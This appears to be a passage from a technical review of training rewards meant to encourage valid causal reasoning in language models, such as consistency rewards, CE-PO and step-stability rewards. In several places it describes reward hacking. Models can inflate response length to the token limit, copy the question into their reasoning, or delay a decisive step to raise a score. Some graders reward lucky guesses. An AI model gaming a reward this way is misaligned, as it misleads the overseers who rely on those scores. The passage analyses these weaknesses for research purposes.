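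A response printed in the paper to illustrate the improvement shows why validity needs a separate check. When transforming a small matrix, the model correctly works out that the first row of the result is 5 8, but then writes that row as 5 5 in the final matrix. Unless this is a misprint, the answer contradicts the clear steps that led to it.

The other remedy adds one of the measures to the reward:

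$$r = r_{\text{out}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad\text{or}\qquad r = r_{\text{out}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

Here $r_{\text{out}}$ is the usual reward for the answer. Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1 gave the best results. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and final accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers rescored the responses with any paraphrase of the question removed.

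The SR reward gives one point for a correct answer and one for reasoning that others can follow, whether or not that reasoning is sound. A response that clearly sets out the comparer's subtraction would earn 0 for its answer and 1 for its reasoning, the same total as a correct answer with reasoning too brief to follow. If doctors had assigned the treatment by coin toss, the comparer's answer would also be correct, and the response would earn the full 2.

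CIR would give the recaller a lower reward because its answer is fixed before it writes anything. But a model could raise its CIR by delaying the decisive step. If the adjuster finished its calculation 90% of the way through the text instead of halfway, its CIR would rise from 0.16 to 0.28, even though its inference would be the same. There is no sign that this was the main effect of training. GPT-4o-mini found more concrete steps and explicit calculations in the responses after training, although their wording became less varied.

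Both additions make training more expensive. SR needs two calls to another company's model for every response. The researchers halved the number of responses per question to four, and they didn't repeat the SR experiment with different random seeds because of the cost. CIR needs no outside model, but it requires testing the model in training on about ten shortened versions of each response.

### Necessity and sufficiency

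Like written reasoning, a second question about the same case can provide extra evidence. It can reveal inconsistencies in a language model's answers, and a program can check both answers against the causal model.

The standard quantities for this are the probabilities of necessity (PN) and sufficiency (PS), two of the quantities in CauGym. If X is a possible cause and Y its effect, each 1 when present and 0 when absent, then

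$$\text{PN}=P(Y_{X=0}=0 \mid X=1,Y=1), \qquad \text{PS}=P(Y_{X=1}=1 \mid X=0,Y=0)$$

In the hospital example, PN is the probability that a treated patient who recovered would not have recovered without the treatment, and PS is the probability that an untreated patient who didn't recover would have recovered with it.

González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, used these quantities to test GPT models on small maths problems. In one, the "cause" is that a whole number from 1 to 400 is divisible by 3, and the effect is that it is divisible by 6. Being divisible by 3 never prevents a number from being divisible by 6, and under that condition both quantities follow from simpler probabilities:

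$$\text{PN}=\frac{P(Y=1)-P(Y=1 \mid do(X=0))}{P(X=1,Y=1)}, \qquad \text{PS}=\frac{P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))-P(Y=1)}{P(X=0,Y=0)}$$

Of the 400 numbers, 66 (16.5%) are divisible by 6. If no number were divisible by 3, none would be divisible by 6, so PN is 0.165/0.165 = 1. If every number were divisible by 3, the 200 even ones (50%) would be divisible by 6. In the original set, 267 numbers (66.75%) are divisible by neither 3 nor 6, so PS is (0.5 − 0.165)/0.6675, or about 0.50.

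To estimate these figures for a model, González and Nori asked it about every number twice, once as the number is and once supposing that its divisibility by 3 were different. GPT-4's answers gave a PN of 0.984 and a PS of 0.505, both close to the true values. GPT-4 did less well on their other problems, and the older models did worse than GPT-4 on most of them. These results are now dated, but it is still useful to know how sensitive the measure is to errors. When González and Nori put random errors into 5% of the true counterfactual answers, the estimated PN fell to between 0.5 and 0.9.

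If a model wrongly says that 5% of all numbers would still be divisible by 6, the formula gives an estimate of (0.165 − 0.05)/0.165, or 0.70. With 20% errors, the estimate is −0.21, which can't be a probability. A model can therefore answer 95% of the counterfactual questions correctly and still be badly wrong about what causes what.

### Right half the time, but never on both questions

PN and PS are averages, so mistakes about different cases can cancel out. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the model's two answers case by case.

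In a hypothetical example, four treated patients all recovered, and none would have recovered without the treatment. For each patient, the prompt gives the relevant facts, and the model must answer whether she recovers with the treatment and whether she would recover without it. The correct answers are yes and no.

| Patient | Correct | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, no | yes, yes | yes, no |
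| 2 | yes, no | yes, yes | yes, no |
| 3 | yes, no | no, no | no, yes |
| 4 | yes, no | no, no | no, yes |

Both models answer each question correctly half the time, so rewarding each answer separately would give the two models the same reward. But model B gets both answers right for two patients, while model A never does. Model A always gives the same answer with and without the treatment, so its answers never show that the treatment made a difference.

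To tell them apart, Hüyük and colleagues give each case a necessity status $\mathcal N$. It is "necessary" if cause and effect both occurred and the effect would not have occurred otherwise, "not necessary" if both occurred and it would have, and "not relevant" in all other cases. The necessity inconsistency rate is how often the model's answers imply the wrong status:

$$\text{N-IR}=P(\hat{\mathcal N}\neq\mathcal N)$$

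It is 1 for model A and 0.5 for model B. A sufficiency status $\mathcal S$ does the same for cases where neither cause nor effect occurred, and two further statuses, $\mathcal{AN}$ and $\mathcal{AS}$, cover the cases where only one of them did. The reward for a pair of answers is the number of statuses that come out right:

$$R=\mathbb 1[\hat{\mathcal N}=\mathcal N]+\mathbb 1[\hat{\mathcal S}=\mathcal S]+\mathbb 1[\widehat{\mathcal{AN}}=\mathcal{AN}]+\mathbb 1[\widehat{\mathcal{AS}}=\mathcal{AS}]$$

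For the patients above, a pair of answers earns 4 if both are correct and 3 if only the answer about what really happened is correct. It earns 2 if that answer is wrong, whether or not the counterfactual answer is correct. Model A averages 2.5 and model B averages 3.

### What the consistency reward achieved

The researchers used this reward to train Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model from 2024, with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model to make the preferred one of two sampled responses more likely. For each pair of questions, the researchers sampled several pairs of answers and preferred those with the higher reward.

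In the main puzzle, Anna, Bill, Cory and Dave get between 1 and 12 sweets each. Dave is happy if Anna and Bill are both happy or if he gets at least 10. The model is given all the numbers and asked whether Dave is happy, and whether he would be if Anna's mood were the opposite. Training on only one of these two kinds of question reduced errors on that kind but didn't reduce the sufficiency inconsistency rate. The consistency reward reduced both kinds of error and the inconsistency rate.

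The prompt states how many sweets everyone got, so these are really intervention questions and don't test abduction.

The results were less clear on three more realistic problems, about breast cancer treatment, power line faults and a school maths question. The table shows the average inconsistency rate relative to the untrained model, so 0.5 means half as much inconsistency and above 1 means more. All three methods used both kinds of question for training.

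| Training → test | SFT | DPO, answers rewarded separately | DPO, consistency reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cause and effect | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Same cause, new effect | 1.14 | 1.42 | 1.80 |
| Same effect, new cause | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| A→B and B→C, then A→C | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| A→C and A→B, then B→C | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| A→C and B→C, then A→B | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Rewarding the two answers together brings no consistent gain. The consistency reward did better than DPO on separate answers in four of the six rows and worse in two, while ordinary imitation of correct answers (SFT) did better than the consistency reward in four. Some of the benefit comes from training on questions about what really happened. In every row where inconsistency fell, SFT on these questions alone achieved about half or more of the reduction achieved by SFT that also included counterfactual questions.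 In the first row, it lowered the rate to 0.73, compared with 0.44 when counterfactual questions were included. In the third row, the figures were 0.49 and 0.42.

All three methods made the models perform worse when the test kept the cause but asked about a new effect. With the consistency reward, inconsistency rose by 80%. The models may have learned how to answer about one effect and wrongly applied that to another. Inconsistency fell by half on the trained cause and effect, so a benchmark that tested only that pair would have missed the increase.

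The consistency reward doesn't depend on the written reasoning, so an invalid argument that ends in two right answers gets the full reward. It does make guessing less effective, since random guesses between two options are both right only a quarter of the time. But the recaller would still do well with the four patients in the example by answering that people recover with treatment and don't recover without it. Detecting the recaller would require a different pairing, such as the helpful and harmful versions of the hospital question. The recaller says yes to both, so it would get no reward if both answers had to be right.

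The reward in this approach takes little work to compute. If the test-writer has a causal model, a program can compute both correct answers, and the reward is a simple count. Hüyük and colleagues' version also needs a language model to reduce each written answer to a yes or no. The method only handles causes and effects that are either present or absent.

### CE-PO: measuring sensitivity inside the model

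Most training questions come without a causal model. For these, some researchers have looked for signs of good reasoning inside the language model. *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, CE-PO. "Causally" refers here to influence from the prompt Z to the reasoning X to the answer Y, so the method applies to questions on any subject.

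A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its embedding. CE-PO calculates how much a tiny change in the embeddings of one part of the text would alter the log-probability of a later part. For the link from reasoning to answer, this is

$$J_{XY}=\frac{\partial \log P(Y \mid Z,X)}{\partial E(X)}$$

where $E(X)$ contains the embeddings of the reasoning. The result is a table of sensitivities, called a Jacobian, with a row for each token. The method makes similar tables for the links from prompt to reasoning and from prompt to answer.

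Raw sensitivities were easy to exploit. When Wang, Huang and colleagues rewarded them directly, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lengthened its responses until they reached the 2,048-token limit. To prevent this, CE-PO shuffles the tokens of the earlier text, which destroys its meaning but keeps its length and vocabulary, and recalculates the sensitivities. It does this four times and removes from the original table the main patterns that also appear in the shuffled ones. With this correction, responses stayed well below the limit.

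Each corrected table then becomes a score between 0 and 1, the share of its total squared sensitivity that lies in a single direction:

$$S=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\lVert \hat J\rVert_F^2}$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is the table's largest singular value, and the denominator is the sum of the table's squared entries. Dividing every entry by 1,000 leaves $S$ unchanged, so the score measures how concentrated the influence is, not how strong it is. Reasoning that hardly affects the answer could score high if its small effect lies in one direction.

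The last step combines the three scores with a score for the answer, $r_{\text{base}}$:

$$R=\left(0.7\,r_{\text{base}}^{\,p}+0.1\,S_{ZX}^{\,p}+0.1\,S_{XY}^{\,p}+0.1\,S_{ZY}^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p=0.2$$

A large $p$ favours the highest score, while a small $p$ penalises a response with any very low score. The answer score is BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference answer, because the researchers found that a 0-or-1 score could make training unstable. But a wrong answer could also have a high BERTScore, since "the treatment helps" and "the treatment harms" are similar sentences with opposite meanings. The formula also allows a wrong answer to receive a higher reward than a correct one. In an invented example, a correct answer with an $r_{\text{base}}$ of 1 and sensitivity scores of 0.2 receives a reward of 0.65, while a wrong answer with an $r_{\text{base}}$ of 0.8 and sensitivity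 scores of 0.6 receives 0.74.

Wang, Huang and colleagues report that CE-PO raised accuracy by 5.49% on average across four datasets, and by up to 9.58%, with GPT-4o-mini judging correctness. They also report that the trained models were more robust to small changes in the questions, including ones that swap correlation for causation. These robustness results bear most directly on causal reasoning. The comparison includes models trained on BERTScore alone, which is a weak reward when answers are either right or wrong. Comparing CE-PO with training that rewards an exact check of the answer would show more clearly what the sensitivities contribute.

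The calculation requires access to the model's internals. It also takes far more compute than checking an answer, because derivatives must be calculated repeatedly for every response. However, it needs no human labels or outside grader during training.

### Rewarding steps that survive a disturbance

Wang, Guo and colleagues, whose experiment on lucky guesses and near-misses appeared earlier, propose a reward for individual steps, Group Causal Counterfactual Policy Optimization. The model marks where each step of its solution begins and ends. At the end of a step, the method takes the model's internal state $u$, a long list of numbers, and reads off the probabilities $q$ that the model would give to the possible answers at that point. It then disturbs the state slightly in several ways and reads the probabilities again. Writing $\tilde u$ and $\tilde q$ for the disturbed versions, the reward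 for the step is

$$\underbrace{\text{mean}\!\left[e^{-\lVert q-\tilde q\rVert^2/\tau}\right]}_{\text{stability}}+\lambda\;\underbrace{\text{mean}\!\left[\frac{\lVert\tilde u\rVert^2}{\lVert u\rVert^2+\varepsilon}\right]}_{\text{expressiveness}}$$

where $\tau$, $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. The first term is high if the answer probabilities barely move. An empty step could be perfectly stable, so the second term is there to penalise states that collapse towards zero when disturbed. Training combines these step rewards with the usual outcome reward.

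Rewarding stability can give credit for a sound step even if a later mistake makes the answer wrong, but stability is a doubtful sign of soundness. The recaller is certain of "yes" from the start, so small disturbances don't change its probabilities and every step gets the highest possible stability score of 1. Suppose the adjuster, partway through its sums, gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, which a disturbance lowers to 0.6. With $\tau$ at 0.1, its stability score is 0.82. The recaller would get a higher reward for each step, whereas CIR would penalise it for having settled on an answer beforehand.

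The expressiveness term doesn't correct this, because it depends on the size of the numbers in the model's state, not on what they represent. A fluent paragraph about the wrong variable could maintain that size as well as a valid calculation could. Only the outcome reward would then penalize the recaller, on questions about harmful treatments.

Wang, Guo and colleagues also treat the several solutions that GRPO samples for a question as counterfactual versions of one another, which is a loose use of the word. A strict counterfactual keeps the hidden facts unchanged, but ordinary sampling makes fresh random choices for each solution. Their preliminary experiment uses school maths, competition maths and programming. They report consistent improvements on a range of benchmarks, but gains on problems like these would be evidence of better problem-solving, not of better reasoning about cause and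 effect.

Disturbing an internal state takes less compute than having the model rewrite its text, but the compute needed still grows with the number of steps and disturbances. Like CE-PO, this method requires access to the model's internals.

### When the step grader follows the wording

The more obvious way to reward steps is to train a second model to grade them, but the two such graders in Wang, Guo and colleagues' experiment favoured lucky guesses. The way developers train these graders is probably the reason. According to the paper, developers typically select example solutions by whether the final answer is correct and treat everything in the unsuccessful ones as bad. A grader trained this way learns to predict whether a solution reaches the correct answer, so it scores lucky guesses highly.

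*Causal Reward Adjustment*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, addresses a related problem, where a step grader gives high scores to logically wrong solutions. The paper attributes this to features of the text that act as confounders. To find them, it trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates another model's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret. It then corrects the grader's scores with the same back-door adjustment an analyst would use to control for severity in the hospital example.

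Suppose a grader gives a step 0.9 when it contains a confident phrase and 0.5 when it doesn't, and 30% of all steps contain the phrase. The adjusted score is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.62, with or without the phrase. The paper reports higher accuracy on maths problems when the adjusted scores are used to choose among several candidate solutions. Neither the grader nor the model that writes the solutions needs retraining, so the main extra requirement is the autoencoder.

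That test involved choosing between finished solutions, whereas a model in training would have many more opportunities to find phrases that the correction had missed. The correction also can't fix a grader's wrong standard of validity. If a grader accepts the comparer's subtraction as a sound way to measure a treatment's effect, it will accept that method in any wording.
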